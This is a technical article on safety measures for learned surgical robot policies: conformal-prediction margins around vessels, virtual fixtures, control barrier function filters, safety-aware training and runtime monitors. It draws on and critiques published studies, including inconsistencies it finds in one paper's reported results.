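With the largest margin, the robot could not reach a tumour edge 5 mm from the vessel. The surgeon might then switch the zone off to finish the operation, and it would no longer protect the vessel.

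### Turning past errors into a margin

Conformal prediction is a way to set the margin from errors that the model has actually made. It needs a calibration set, meaning cases that played no part in training and for which the right answer is known. Suppose an expert has outlined the vessel in scans of 99 such patients. The procedure has three steps:

1. For each patient, find the smallest margin that would have made the model's outline contain the whole vessel.
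2. Sort the 99 margins from smallest to largest.
3. For 90% coverage, use the 90th as the margin for every new patient.

This works because a new patient is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. With 99 calibration patients and one new patient, the chance that the new one needs a margin no larger than the 90th smallest calibration margin is at least 90%. In general, with *n* calibration cases and a permitted failure rate α, the margin is the *k*th smallest, where *k* is (*n* + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. The method requires no assumption about how the model works or about the shape of the error distribution.

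Coverage of 1 − α requires at least 1/α − 1 cases, which is 19 for 95% coverage, 99 for 99% and 999 for 99.9%. With only the minimum number of cases, the worst one sets the margin. A thousand video frames from ten patients don't count as a thousand cases, because frames from the same patient resemble each other. Research papers commonly use 90% coverage, which would leave part of the vessel outside its zone in up to one patient in ten.

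Mossina and Friedrich (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Image Segmentation Using Morphological Prediction Sets*, applied the method to images of bowel polyps by expanding the model's outline pixel by pixel. When they aimed to include 99% of the polyp in 90% of images, the marked area grew to 1.8 times its original size. When they raised the target to 95% of images, the area grew to 4.1 times its original size. The measured coverage was close to the target in both cases.

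Strict targets can make the marked area too large to be useful. Gaillochet, Desrosiers and Lombaert (2026), in *Anatomically-aware conformal prediction for medical image segmentation with random walks*, outlined the right ventricle on heart MRI and calibrated with only 20 images. Their guarantee is a related one that limits the average share of the structure that the marked area misses. When they tightened this limit from 10% to 5%, a standard method's marked area grew from 2.4 to about 20 times the size of the original outline. With their own method, which spreads the model's confidence across similar-looking pixels, it was about 3.2 times the size. A better method can therefore leave much more working space with the same data.

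Other recent work adapts the margin to the task. Bereska, Karimi and Samavi (2026), in *SACP*, expand the region near vessels and critical organs on scans of pancreatic tumours. *Automated C-Arm Positioning via Conformal Landmark Localization* (2025) describes spheres around the predicted landmarks used to position an X-ray arm, with larger spheres where the model is less certain. If the outline marks tissue that the robot is allowed to cut, the margin must go inwards, and *Controlling False Positives in Image Segmentation via Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives a method for shrinking the outline. Sangalli, Sarwin and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal forecasting for surgical instrument trajectory*, predict a range for an instrument's next movement, and describe this as the first use of conformal prediction in surgical guidance.

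No reasonable margin around a vessel can cover a branch that the model has missed completely. Vargas and colleagues show how conformal prediction can hide this problem. They capped the margin at 20 voxels (the small cubes that make up a scan), and in 15.7% of cases even that margin did not cover the whole tumour. The formal guarantee applied only to the capped score. It held in 100% of test cases, but the marked region contained the whole tumour in only 84.2%, below the 90% target. They address this by reporting two figures, one for the margin around what the model found and one for how much it may have missed.

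A margin calibrated on segmentation errors covers only those errors. If each of four links in the chain has its own 95% margin, the chance that at least one fails can be as high as 20%. A team could instead calibrate the whole chain by moving the instrument to known points in a phantom or in animal tissue and recording how far the calculated distance differs from the real one. This doesn't require the links' errors to be independent, but each calibration case requires an experiment, and the phantom has to move and deform like a patient.

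### Why average coverage does not protect the unusual patient

The guarantee applies only when new patients come from the same population as the calibration cases and are imaged in the same way. In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) trained models on tissue images from three hospitals and tested them on images from two others. Coverage fell below the target level until they recalibrated with 1,000 of the new images. A surgical team would probably need to recalibrate after changing its scanner or camera, and would certainly need to after developers retrain the model.

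Even when the assumption holds, the promised rate is an average over all patients. Suppose that 5% of patients have an artery in an unusual place. A margin that covers the artery in 94% of the other patients but only 20% of these still covers it in just over 90% of patients overall. The unusual patients are also the most likely to be injured, because the surgeon may not expect the artery to be there either. Mehrtens and colleagues found this pattern in photographs of skin, where overall coverage met its target but coverage was below target for melanoma and above it for harmless moles.

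In gallbladder surgery, for example, surgeons are supposed to reach the "critical view of safety" before clipping anything. This means clearing the tissue until they can see two, and only two, structures entering the gallbladder. In *When accuracy hides risk*, Xiang, Yu and Xu (2026) tested a model that uses video to confirm that the surgeon has reached this view. They set its threshold to wrongly confirm no more than 10% of inadequate views on average. In 39 test videos, one of three experts had accepted the view but the panel as a whole had not. The model wrongly confirmed eight of these, or 21%.

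A stricter rule that also limited errors among the disputed videos reduced the wrong confirmations from eight to two, but the share of adequate views that the model confirmed in time fell from 35% to 10%. Xiang and colleagues prove, for a simplified model of how expert panels vote, that improving the AI model's accuracy does not lower its error rate on disputed cases if the threshold controls only the average error rate.

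Calibrating each group of patients separately can be unreliable for rare groups because they have few cases. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026), a study of Alzheimer's disease, found that separate calibration left 71% of high-risk subgroups below the target coverage, compared with 44% when all patients were pooled. When a patient's scan shows unusual vessels, having a surgeon draw the zone by hand is probably safer than relying on a margin calibrated on other people.

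### Bone and soft tissue

Bone is the easier case because it keeps its shape. A tracker fixed to the bone moves with it, so the system can update the position of the whole bone from a few points. Han, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Human-Robot Surgery for Mandibular Angle Split Osteotomy*, attached a tracker to a dental splint on a phantom jaw. They measured errors of 0.32 mm for registration, 0.65 mm for aligning the robot with the tracking camera and 1.06 mm for tracking. These errors add up to 2.03 mm in the worst case, and their root-sum-square is about 1.3 mm. The average drilling error was 1.85 mm. Drilling may have added some error, but the root-sum-square would still have underestimated the total.

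A tracker can also compensate for an inaccurate arm. In *Collaborative Drill Alignment in Surgical Robotics* (2025), the drill tip position calculated from the robot's own measurements was off by 2.81 mm. An outer control loop can correct any constant part of this error.

But rigid anatomy does not guarantee a small error. The jaw surface registration had errors of 4 to 7 mm even though it involved bone, but it relied on matching the exposed surface. Even the orthopaedic robots that limit bone cutting depend on the tracker staying firmly attached.

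A tracker gives the position of one spot in soft tissue, but the tissue around it can stretch or fold. The liver changes shape as the patient breathes and as instruments push on it, which *Preoperative-to-intraoperative Liver Registration for Laparoscopic Surgery via Latent-Grounded Correspondence Constraints* (2026) lists among the main obstacles to aligning a scan with the camera image. The camera also shows only a small part of the surface, as *PIVOTS* (2025) points out, so the software has to infer the position of deep vessels from that part.

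One practical way to follow moving anatomy is to put a tracker in it. *SlicerROS2* (2025) describes NaviKnife, a navigation platform for breast surgery in which a needle placed in the tumour carries an electromagnetic tracker, so the computed boundary can follow the tumour as the breast moves. This works for a compact lump that the surgeon will remove anyway, but a surgeon would not put a needle in an artery just to track it. For vessels in soft tissue, the realistic options are frequent new images, a wide margin, or both.

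### Checking the zone without the same image model

A margin handles errors of a few millimetres, but it does not help if the model has marked the wrong vessel or someone has knocked the tracker. The zone therefore also needs a check that uses different information. A second network trained on the same scans is a poor choice for this check because it may well make the same mistakes.

Touch can provide different information. A robot with a force sensor can carry out the landmark check suggested above for the TruDi navigation system by itself, moving slowly towards a bone until the sensor detects contact. A mismatch between the expected and measured positions shows that there is an error somewhere in the system, but not where it is. The check is less precise on soft tissue, because the surface gives way before the force is large enough to register. Force sensing also can't locate a vessel beneath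 the surface, and the robot shouldn't touch the vessel to find it, because the margin is meant to prevent that contact. In Han and colleagues' system, the surgeon instead pushes the drill forward by hand and can feel the resistance change.

A second imaging sensor can measure the tip or the vessel directly. *High-Precision Surgical Robotic System for Intraocular Procedures* (2025) describes an eye-surgery robot whose tip position is measured by optical coherence tomography, a light-based imaging method. The measured position typically differed from the position calculated from the joints by 0.454 mm before calibration and 0.056 mm after it. For deeper tissue, ultrasound can show where a vessel is now rather than where it was on the earlier scan. *DefSynUS* (2026) presents a learned method for identifying vessels inside the liver on ultrasound. Because the method is learned and draws on CT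 data, it is only partly independent of a zone made from the CT scan.

The alarm threshold for disagreement between the two measurements should depend on the errors in both. If the zone's position has a typical error of 2.9 mm and the second sensor has one of 1.0 mm, and the errors are independent, the measurements will typically differ by about 3 mm. An alarm set at 6 mm would go off falsely in about 5% of checks and would usually miss a real shift of 3 mm. The check is therefore good at catching large errors but does not justify a smaller margin.

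The surgeon can also confirm the zone before the robot starts, and again after the tissue has moved noticeably. The accuracy of this check depends partly on the display. In the head and neck study, people placed a spot a median of 14.2 mm away when they had only a spoken description, compared with 3.2 mm when an overlay marked it. But an overlay that uses the zone's registration shares its errors, so the surgeon has to compare it with something visible in the patient, such as the edge of an organ or the pulse of the artery. If a vessel is buried in fat, there may be nothing visible to compare.

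Xiang and colleagues cite video reviews in which surgeons often had not reached the critical view when they believed they had. They also warn that a system's confirmation can make people less careful. They therefore treat the model's confirmation as advice and ask the surgeon to check the view separately before clipping. For a no-go zone, the equivalent would be to have the surgeon point out the vessel before the overlay appears, and to keep the robot still if the surgeon's position for the vessel doesn't match the model's.

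## Correcting unsafe commands before they reach the motors

Once a team has chosen a no-go zone and its margin, the safety layer needs a rule for changing commands that would break that limit. The simplest rule is a fixed cap on speed or force, which doesn't require knowing where the vessel is. Virtual fixtures and control barrier functions use the distance to the zone, so they can restrict the robot near the vessel without restricting it elsewhere.

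### Fixed caps

A speed cap reduces only commands above a set speed. Suppose the cap is 20 mm/s and the policy commands 30 mm/s forwards and 10 mm/s sideways. Capping each direction separately gives 20 mm/s forwards and 10 mm/s sideways, which turns the instrument's path by about eight degrees. Scaling both speeds by the same factor gives about 19 mm/s forwards and 6 mm/s sideways, which keeps the direction. Scaling is the better choice near a vessel, because a cap shouldn't change the direction the policy commanded.

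Caps depend on very few inputs, so they still work when the camera freezes or the registration is wrong. But the same limit applies everywhere. If 5 mm/s is the fastest acceptable speed near the vessel, the tip must also cross 60 mm of empty space at that speed, which takes 12 seconds instead of two at 30 mm/s. A speed cap also can't keep the tip out of the vessel; it only limits how fast the tip enters. Force caps have a similar weakness, because a sharp blade can cut a vessel with very little force. Caps are most useful as a backstop behind a filter that uses the zone's position.

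The NAVIO, a handheld tool for knee surgery, slows or stops its cutting burr when the tip crosses the planned boundary, according to *Real-time active constraint generation and enforcement for surgical tools*.

### Virtual fixtures

A virtual fixture is a software boundary or guide that the operator can feel. Forbidden-region fixtures keep the instrument out of a critical structure, and guidance fixtures hold it to a path. An early example in bone surgery was ACROBOT, short for "active-constraint robot", which *Orthopedic surgical robotic systems in knee arthroplasty* describes as a prototype of today's haptic systems. The surgeon moved the cutter, and the robot confined it to a planned area. Similarly, the Mako knee robot pushes back or stops the saw blade when the surgeon is about to move it out of the permitted zone, as *Individualized alignment in total knee arthroplasty using image-based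 robotic assistance* explains.

In *Touching the tumor boundary*, Connolly, Ungi and colleagues (2025) built a forbidden-region fixture for removing breast tumours. Their software represents the tip of the blade as a small ball that cannot cross a boundary set 4 mm outside a computer model of the tumour. The 4 mm covers a 2 mm clinical margin and 1 to 2 mm of tracking error. If the real tip crosses the boundary, the ball stays on the boundary, and the robot pushes the surgeon's hand back with a force proportional to the distance between the ball and the tip.

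Such a fixture resists the surgeon but cannot always stop them. Connolly and colleagues' device could push with at most 3.3 N. At an assumed stiffness of 1 N per millimetre, it would reach that limit 3.3 mm past the boundary, and a surgeon who pushed harder would meet no additional resistance.

Six people tested the system on gel-wax breast models. In the final round, two left much less tumour behind with the fixture than without it, while the other four had similar results either way. The average resection took 13.9 minutes with the fixture and 9.8 without, partly because people spent time feeling for the boundary. They also removed slightly more tissue with the fixture. The test was too small to measure the benefit, but it shows that a fixture can change how people work as well as where they cut.

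A boundary also protects only the anatomy its designers planned for. *Surgical technique of robotic arm-assisted total knee arthroplasty*, by Oshima, Yoshida and Majima (2026), describes ten knee replacements in which the surgeon opened the joint from the outer side. The Mako program assumes the more common inner approach, so its planned blade path ran through the patellar tendon, and the boundary blocked the arm from moving in the direction the surgeon wanted. The surgeon shielded the tendon with a metal instrument and cut carefully between the tendon and the boundary. The boundaries seem to help with conventional approaches. *Robotic systems in total knee arthroplasty* cites cadaver studies that found less soft-tissue injury with robotic knee replacement than with conventional cutting guides.

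Fixtures that push on a surgeon's hand need some adaptation for a learned policy, which has no hand. The software could add the virtual push to the policy's command. But if the push begins only at the boundary, a policy that keeps commanding 30 mm/s will move the tip past it until the push is strong enough to cancel the command. *Safety-Ensured Control Framework for Robotic Endoscopic Task Automation* (Kim, Iturrate and colleagues, 2025) criticizes fixtures because they typically switch on abruptly, which can cause unintended movements, and because they lack formal guarantees. The second criticism is too broad, since researchers have formally proved the safety of at least one virtual fixture. Slowing the tip before it reaches the boundary avoids the abrupt switch.

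### The barrier condition in one dimension

A control barrier function turns the distance to the boundary into a speed limit. Let *h* be the distance in millimetres from the instrument tip to the edge of the no-go zone, so that *h* is positive outside the zone and negative inside it. The filter requires

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −γ*h*

where γ, the gain, is a positive number that the designer chooses. Since the approach speed *v* is the rate at which *h* shrinks, this is the same as

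*v* ≤ γ*h*

With a gain of 5 per second, the tip may approach the boundary at up to 50 mm/s from 10 mm away and 10 mm/s from 2 mm away, and once at the boundary it may not move any closer. If the policy commands a steady 30 mm/s towards the vessel, the filter does nothing until the tip is 6 mm from the boundary, because 5 × 6 = 30. Within 6 mm, it keeps the approach speed proportional to the remaining distance.

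Suppose the tip always approaches the boundary at the highest permitted speed. Then d*h*/d*t* = −5*h*, and starting from 6 mm, the distance after *t* seconds is 6*e*<sup>−5*t*</sup> mm. It falls to 0.6 mm after about half a second and to 0.04 mm after one second, but never reaches zero. A slower approach leaves the tip further away, so the tip never crosses the boundary at any permitted speed.

This argument assumes that the tip moves exactly as commanded. Suppose slack cables or moving tissue can make the tip approach the zone up to 5 mm/s faster than commanded. At the boundary, the filter commands zero speed, but the tip may still drift inwards at 5 mm/s. In the worst case, it settles 1 mm inside the zone, where the filter commands a 5 mm/s retreat that cancels the drift.

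The remedy is to subtract the error from the limit, so that the commanded approach speed may be at most 5*h* − 5. The policy's 30 mm/s is now too fast from 7 mm inwards, and the filter stops commanding any approach at 1 mm:

| Distance to the zone | Command sent, no error allowance | Command sent, 5 mm/s error allowance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 30 mm/s | 30 mm/s |
| 7 mm | 30 mm/s | 30 mm/s |
| 6 mm | 30 mm/s | 25 mm/s |
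| 4 mm | 20 mm/s | 15 mm/s |
| 2 mm | 10 mm/s | 5 mm/s |
| 1 mm | 5 mm/s | 0 |
| 0.5 mm | 2.5 mm/s | Retreat at 2.5 mm/s |

If the error pushes the tip closer than 1 mm, the filter commands a retreat. Even with the full 5 mm/s error, the real approach speed is then at most 5*h*, as the original condition requires, so the tip stays out.

The extra distance is the error divided by the gain. Raising the gain from 5 to 10 would cut it from 1 mm to 0.5 mm and let the tip work closer to the vessel, but the motors would have to brake harder. To follow the speed limit from 30 mm/s, they must brake at the gain times the speed, which is 150 mm/s² for a gain of 5 and 600 mm/s² for a gain of 20. A robot that can brake at only 500 mm/s² could not follow the limit at a gain of 20. Kim and colleagues state a similar condition, that the controller that tracks the commanded velocity must settle faster than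 the barrier gain.

Delay also limits the gain. A real filter sends new commands at intervals, and the tip keeps moving on the old one in between. With a gain of 5 per second and a new command every 10 milliseconds, the tip can cover at most 5% of the remaining distance in one interval. If the gain times the interval exceeds one, the tip can cross the boundary in a single step. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) prove in *CBF-RL* that a filter designed for continuous motion but run in steps can lose a small additional distance, which shrinks to zero as the steps get shorter.

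The choice of gain is therefore a compromise between working space and tolerance for error. When Hu and colleagues raised the gain from 5 to 25 in a simple path-following test, the average safety margin fell by about half. They warn that a high gain can leave the robot too little control to compensate for delays or a poor motion model, and that a very low gain can interfere with the task.

### Finding the nearest safe command

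In three dimensions, and with several zones, the filter looks for the command closest to the policy's that satisfies all the speed limits at once. For an instrument tip that follows velocity commands, the problem is:

```
minimise     |u − u_des|²
subject to   n_i · u ≥ −γ h_i + e      for every zone i
```

Here *u*<sub>des</sub> is the velocity the policy commands and *u* is the velocity the filter sends. For each zone, *h<sub>i</sub>* is the distance from the tip to the zone, *n<sub>i</sub>* is a unit vector pointing away from the zone, and *e* is the error allowance. The filter minimises a squared quantity under limits that are linear in *u*, so this is a quadratic program, which computers can solve quickly and reliably. If the robot's motion does not match the commanded velocity, the left side of the limit becomes the rate of change of *h<sub>i</sub>* that a model of the robot predicts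 for command *u*.

With a single zone, the filter can calculate the corrected command from a formula, as Yang and colleagues do. If the policy's command already meets the limit, the filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise it reduces the speed towards the zone just enough to meet the limit. Suppose the tip is 2 mm from the vessel, the gain is 5, there is no error allowance, and the policy commands 30 mm/s towards the vessel and 10 mm/s along it. The filter reduces the speed towards the vessel to 10 mm/s and leaves the speed along it at 10 mm/s.

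Kim and colleagues applied the same kind of program to a simulated endoscopic robot that cuts around early tumours in the gut. Each tumour had its own boundary, and the researchers deliberately placed some points of the cutting path inside a boundary. In three scenarios, with one or two tumours, the tip stayed outside every boundary. However, the simulation supplied the exact tumour positions and an accurate robot model. Kim and colleagues point out that a real endoscopic robot is driven by cables and has no room for joint sensors, so its tip velocity is hard to measure.

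The nearest safe command is not always useful for the task. If the needle lies directly behind the vessel, the policy's command points straight through the vessel, with no sideways part. The filter removes the inward part, which leaves no motion, so the tip gets stuck at the boundary. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) shows this in simulation with a circular obstacle, where a simple controller behind a filter always got stuck at the obstacle's edge from some starting points. For controllers of this type, no choice of settings removes every such sticking point. At best, a designer can make the remaining point unstable, so that a small disturbance frees the robot.

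A filter can also reduce accuracy without stopping the robot. In *Active Constraints for Simultaneous Guidance and Safety in Handheld Micromanipulation*, Ho, MacLachlan and Riviere (2026) tested a handheld device that moves a needle relative to the user's hand. Four beginners had to hold the needle tip on a target for five minutes without letting the shaft touch the edge of a small hole it passed through, much as an eye surgeon works through a tiny port. The results, averaged over the four people, were:

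| Assistance | Share of time touching the hole | Longest contact | Tip error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 95 s | 0.36 mm |
| Tremor reduction | 72.0% | 217 s | 0.47 mm |
| Barrier filter | 0.2% | 0.9 s | 1.11 mm |
| Barrier filter with guidance to the target | 0.3% | 0.4 s | 0.38 mm |

The filter nearly eliminated contact but tripled the tip error, because the smallest movement that kept the shaft clear of the hole also moved the tip off the target. Ho and colleagues restored the accuracy by making the program also minimise the tip's distance from the target, so that the device favoured safe movements that kept the tip in place. A filter for a surgical policy could do something similar if it had a simple description of the task, but it would be harder to check.

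### When no command is safe

The quadratic program has no solution when its limits contradict each other, which can happen when the tip is in a narrow gap between two zones. With the gain of 5 and the 5 mm/s error allowance from before, the filter has to keep the tip 1 mm away from each zone. If the gap is narrower than 2 mm, no command is acceptable, because moving away from one vessel means moving towards the other. The 4.4 mm margin in the earlier example left only 1.2 mm between the zones of two neighbouring vessels, so the program would have no solution there even though the tip was outside both zones.

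Another cause is a robot that cannot retreat fast enough. If tissue moves towards the tip at 10 mm/s and the tip is 1 mm away, a gain of 5 allows the gap to close at no more than 5 mm/s, so the robot must retreat at 5 mm/s or more. A fixed speed cap of 3 mm/s prevents this, so the cap conflicts with the barrier even though both are meant to protect the patient. A team that combines caps and barriers needs to check them together. Kim and colleagues assume that some safe region exists, but as the narrow gap shows, such a region can still contain points where no safe command exists.

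The filter must send the motors a command even when no command satisfies every limit. Ho and colleagues let their program break the safety limit by a variable amount, called slack, but penalise this so heavily that it happens only when no other solution exists. They never relax the limits on the mechanism, because the device cannot move further than its parts allow and trying to might damage it.

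Slack keeps the robot running, but a command that relies on it is only the least unsafe one available. The filter should then raise an alarm, and in many cases the robot should switch to a fallback controller. In Ho and colleagues' trials with guidance, the device never used more than 78% of its travel, so lack of travel probably does not explain the remaining contacts. Errors larger than the 0.2 mm safety margin are a more likely cause.

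### Testing a barrier filter on surgical policies

Hu and colleagues put these parts together in SSP, the system that steered a dVRK around no-go zones. It has four steps:

1. Learn a motion model. A small neural network learns from 100 demonstrations of each task how the instrument moves in response to a command.
2. Measure the model's error. The team records the largest difference between predicted and actual velocity, and between predicted and actual position.
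3. Set two barriers. The spatial barrier keeps the tip out of the no-go zone, and the behavioural barrier keeps the robot near states that appear in the demonstrations, where the model should be accurate.
4. Solve the quadratic program at every step, allowing for the largest errors measured.

The behavioural barrier is needed because the filter relies on a learned model. If the robot moved into unfamiliar states, the model might predict that a command leads away from the vessel when it actually leads towards it.

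The team tested SSP in simulation on four tasks: reaching a needle, picking one up, retrieving gauze, and moving a block from one peg to another. Each task had a version with a cylindrical zone and one with a spherical zone. SSP filtered commands from three controllers: DEX, which learns by trial and reward with help from demonstrations; the diffusion policy, which imitates demonstrations; and a conventional path follower with no learned policy. The team ran each of the 24 combinations 60 times.

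Each cell below gives the percentage of runs in which the tip entered the zone, first without the filter and then with it. The figure in brackets is the percentage of filtered runs that completed the task without entering the zone, or "safe success".

| Task and zone | DEX | Diffusion policy | Path follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach needle, cylinder | 50 → 0 (100) | 58 → 12 (50) | 92 → 17 (27) |
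| Reach needle, sphere | 70 → 0 (100) | 82 → 7 (45) | 92 → 0 (100) |
| Retrieve gauze, cylinder | 72 → 0 (68) | 75 → 18 (20) | 98 → 0 (98) |
| Retrieve gauze, sphere | 50 → 0 (82) | 83 → 2 (28) | 100 → 0 (100) |
| Pick up needle, cylinder | 98 → 0 (87) | 100 → 5 (12) | 100 → 0 (88) |
| Pick up needle, sphere | 98 → 0 (62) | 97 → 2 (12) | 100 → 0 (87) |
| Move block, cylinder | 57 → 0 (65) | 100 → 10 (65) | 68 → 8 (20) |
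| Move block, sphere | 58 → 0 (55) | 100 → 0 (97) | 47 → 0 (22) |

When DEX picked up a needle near the cylinder, the filter cut its collision rate from 98% to zero (the paper's text rounds the first figure up to 100%). With the filter, DEX had no collisions in 480 runs across all eight settings. If those settings are similar enough to pool, its true collision rate is probably below about 0.6%.

The other controllers did less well. The filter reduced collisions in every setting, but some remained in nine of the 24 settings, so it did not meet the theorem's guarantee there. Seven of those nine settings used the diffusion policy, and in three of the nine, collisions still occurred in 12% to 18% of runs.

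With either zone, the diffusion policy's safe success rate was only 12% when picking up a needle. The filter may have left the robot stuck at the boundary, or the detour may have taken it to positions that the policy's demonstrations did not cover, but Hu and colleagues do not establish which. The type of policy does not fully explain the low rate, since a diffusion policy reached 97% when moving a block near a sphere.

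Some of the published figures seem inconsistent. Safe successes are a subset of all successes, so the safe success rate cannot be higher than the overall success rate in the same set of runs. Yet for picking up a needle near the cylinder, the path follower has an overall success rate of 78% and a safe success rate of 88%. For gauze near a sphere, DEX's rates are 74% and 82%.

The two figures apparently come from different runs. In every filtered row, the overall success rate is identical to that of the unfiltered controller, including the margin of error, and Hu and colleagues define it as the original performance of the base policy. With 60 runs per setting, chance alone could explain why the filtered controller did somewhat better in a few cases. The paper doesn't report how often the filtered controllers completed the task overall, so the diffusion policy's listed 99% for picking up a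 needle near the cylinder doesn't apply with the filter on. Safe success was 12% and collisions were 5% with the filter, so the policy can have completed at most 17% of those runs.

The reported safety margins can also mislead, because they are averages over many runs. Hu and colleagues take positive margins as confirmation that the filtered robot stayed within its limits, but the average is positive even in the setting where 17% of runs entered the zone.

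In the dVRK trials described earlier, the team ran DEX on needle pickup and gauze retrieval, using the model and policy from simulation unchanged. The filtered policy had no violations in ten trials, which is good evidence that the filter works on real hardware. Ten trials are too few to show that it works nearly every time, because the result is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 26% at 95% confidence. The team also demonstrated a cut on a model lung, in which the path follower left its planned line to avoid a spherical zone and then rejoined it.

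### What the theorem assumes

Hu and colleagues' safety proof follows the one-dimensional argument above, with the measured model error in place of the 5 mm/s. The proof holds only while the error stays within the largest value the team observed, and a later run could exceed that value.

The behavioural barrier is meant to prevent this, but the model may be inaccurate even close to a demonstration. The barrier may also have been loose. The team set the permitted distance from the demonstrations to 0.5, in units that combine position with orientation, while the paths in their simplest tests were 0.30 to 0.75 metres long.

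The filter can make the model less accurate by pushing the robot off its usual path. In all eight settings with the diffusion policy, the largest velocity error was larger with the filter than without it. When the policy moved a block near a sphere, this error was about 11 times as large. An error bound should therefore come from runs with the filter on, and the team should measure it again after any change to the policy.

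Large model errors do not explain all the collisions, though, because the path follower had far larger errors than the diffusion policy but entered the zone in fewer settings. The proof also depends on the quadratic program always having a solution and on the filter correcting the command continuously rather than in steps, and either assumption could have failed.

The shape of the zone may also matter. Six of the nine settings with remaining collisions used a cylindrical zone, whose barrier blends the distance from its side with the distance from its ends. Some ways of blending slightly overestimate the distance near the rim, which would let the tip cross the zone's boundary there. Kim and colleagues avoid this by replacing a sharp-cornered safe region with a smooth one that lies entirely inside it.

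Even if every assumption holds, the theorem covers much less than the safety of a patient:

- The zones do not move. A vessel that shifts with breathing would need an extra term for its speed, or a larger error allowance.
- The team placed the zones by hand, so the results do not include any error from an image model or registration.
- Only the position of the tip is limited. The shaft, the open jaws or a curved needle in the gripper could enter the zone while the tip stays outside.
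- The zones on the dVRK were a sphere with a radius of 40 mm and a cylinder with a radius of 34 mm, far larger than most vessels.

A team could address the third point by adding limits for several places along the shaft and the needle. Each limit adds a constraint to the quadratic program and makes it more likely that no command satisfies them all.

### Building the limit into training

A developer can also train the policy to respect the limit, so that it seldom or never commands something unsafe. The simplest way is to subtract a penalty from the policy's reward whenever it gets too close to an obstacle. Yang and colleagues compared this with using a filter during training, on a simulated task in which a point-like robot had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. In their combined method, the filter corrected unsafe commands during training and the policy lost reward whenever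 it needed correcting. Each version faced 1,000 random layouts:

| Training method | Success with the filter on | Success with the filter off |
|---|---|---|
| No safety measures | Not reported | 51.4% |
| Penalty only | Not reported | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

Training made a large difference but did not replace the filter. With the combined method, switching the filter off raised the failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%. When the team added random disturbances to the motion, success stayed at 99.0% with the filter and fell to 91.7% without it.

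The policy trained behind the filter without a penalty did almost as well as the best version while the filter was on. With the filter off, it did worse than a policy with no safety training, presumably because it had learned to rely on the corrections. In a medical robot, such a policy would be most dangerous when the filter failed.

Yang and colleagues nevertheless prefer to run their humanoid robot without a filter, and it avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without one. They argue that noisy position estimates make an explicit filter unreliable, and that humanoids have little computing power to spare. Noisy estimates are a problem in surgery too, since a filter can't correct errors in the position of the vessel. Limited computing power is a weaker objection there, because these programs are quick to solve. Ho and colleagues solved two of them in an average of 27 microseconds, within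 a control cycle of one millisecond.

*A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Safety-Aware Haptic Shared Control in Surgical Robotics* (Zhang, Handwerker and Varga, 2026) studies three methods of training a policy to push a simulated instrument around a rigid obstacle while a person pushes the same instrument. Two methods used penalties. The third optimised the task subject to a separate safety constraint, so that good performance could not compensate for a collision.

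The constrained policies were more cautious and less precise. The team tested policies trained with a spherical obstacle on a cube in a new position, without retraining them. The constrained policy never touched the cube, while the better-performing penalty method overlapped it in about 1% of time steps. With a more complicated obstacle, the constrained policy again had no collisions, but it strayed from the planned path by about 26 mm on average, compared with 8 mm for that penalty method. No policy came within the required 10 mm of the goal in that test.

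Two people then operated the system for 60 runs in total. The constrained policies completed all 20 of their runs without a collision, whereas three of the four penalty-trained policies had collisions. Zhang and colleagues present this as a feasibility test and say that their collision rates are measurements, not formal guarantees. They regard constrained training and run-time filters as complementary and suggest combining them.

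That combination makes sense for a surgical policy. Training reduces how often the filter has to intervene, which lowers the risk of the robot getting stuck. In *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, after training with the filter in place, the controller that had got stuck at the obstacle reached its goal from every starting point tested. The filter can catch unsafe commands that remain after training. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that developers should also test the policy in simulation with the filter switched off to see how much the policy depends on it.

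## Detecting when the learned component can no longer be trusted

A safety filter would not notice that a robot had dropped its needle. The policy could carry on stitching with empty jaws while every command stayed within the limits. Runtime monitors are meant to catch failures like this. There are four established kinds, and a fifth, based on vision-language models, is now in development:

| Monitor | What it needs | What it misses | Is it learned? |
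|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in temporal logic | Signals such as the tip's position, and a written rule for each hazard | Hazards for which nobody wrote a rule | No, but its inputs may be |
| Physical model of the arm | An accurate model of the motors and joints | Wrong commands that the arm carries out correctly | Usually not |
| Gesture-specific error detectors | Many recordings with labelled errors | Rare errors, and gestures with few examples | Yes |
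| Uncertainty measures | Several trained policies, and familiar runs to set a threshold | Errors on which the policies agree | Yes |
| Vision-language models | Camera images and a description of the task | Hazards the model does not recognise, and fast events | Yes |

A learned monitor provides statistical evidence, not a guarantee. Its detection rate was measured in particular test runs, and the unfamiliar situations it should catch may also be unfamiliar to the monitor. A deterministic rule does provide a guarantee, but only that the alarm will sound when the signals break the rule.

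### Rules over the robot's signals

Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about how signals change over time. Gogoladze, Alechina and colleagues (2024), in *Run-time Monitoring for Robot-Assisted Surgery*, give this rule for operations near the aorta:

□(distance > *d*)

The box means "always", so the rule requires the distance from the instrument tip to the aorta to stay greater than *d*. Other rules describe a sequence, for example that the tip should keep advancing along a straight wound *until* the surgeon ties the knot. Software converts each rule into a small state machine that reads every new set of signals and reports whether the rule still holds.

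Choosing *d* is difficult. An alarm at zero distance is correct but too late, while an alarm at 1 cm would sound during work that must be done closer than that. Gogoladze and colleagues suggest that a good rule would also depend on the phase of the operation and the tip's speed and direction. They tried their approach on position data from two stitches made with dVRK arms, but reported no error rates.

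The same group later tested a monitor during a real operation, in *Run-time verification of robot-assisted surgery using visual input* (Gogoladze, van Jaarsveld and colleagues, 2025). The monitor used the surgeon's video because the manufacturer of the da Vinci does not give researchers access to the robot's sensors. A learned image model looked for four types of instrument, and a temporal-logic rule required all four to be in view at all times. The monitor ran for 15 minutes of a stomach cancer operation and gave the surgeon no warnings, because the study tested only whether monitoring was feasible.

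Processing kept up with the video, since a new frame arrived every 40 milliseconds and the slowest frame took 36 milliseconds to process. The rule check took at most 6.1 milliseconds of the processing time for any frame.

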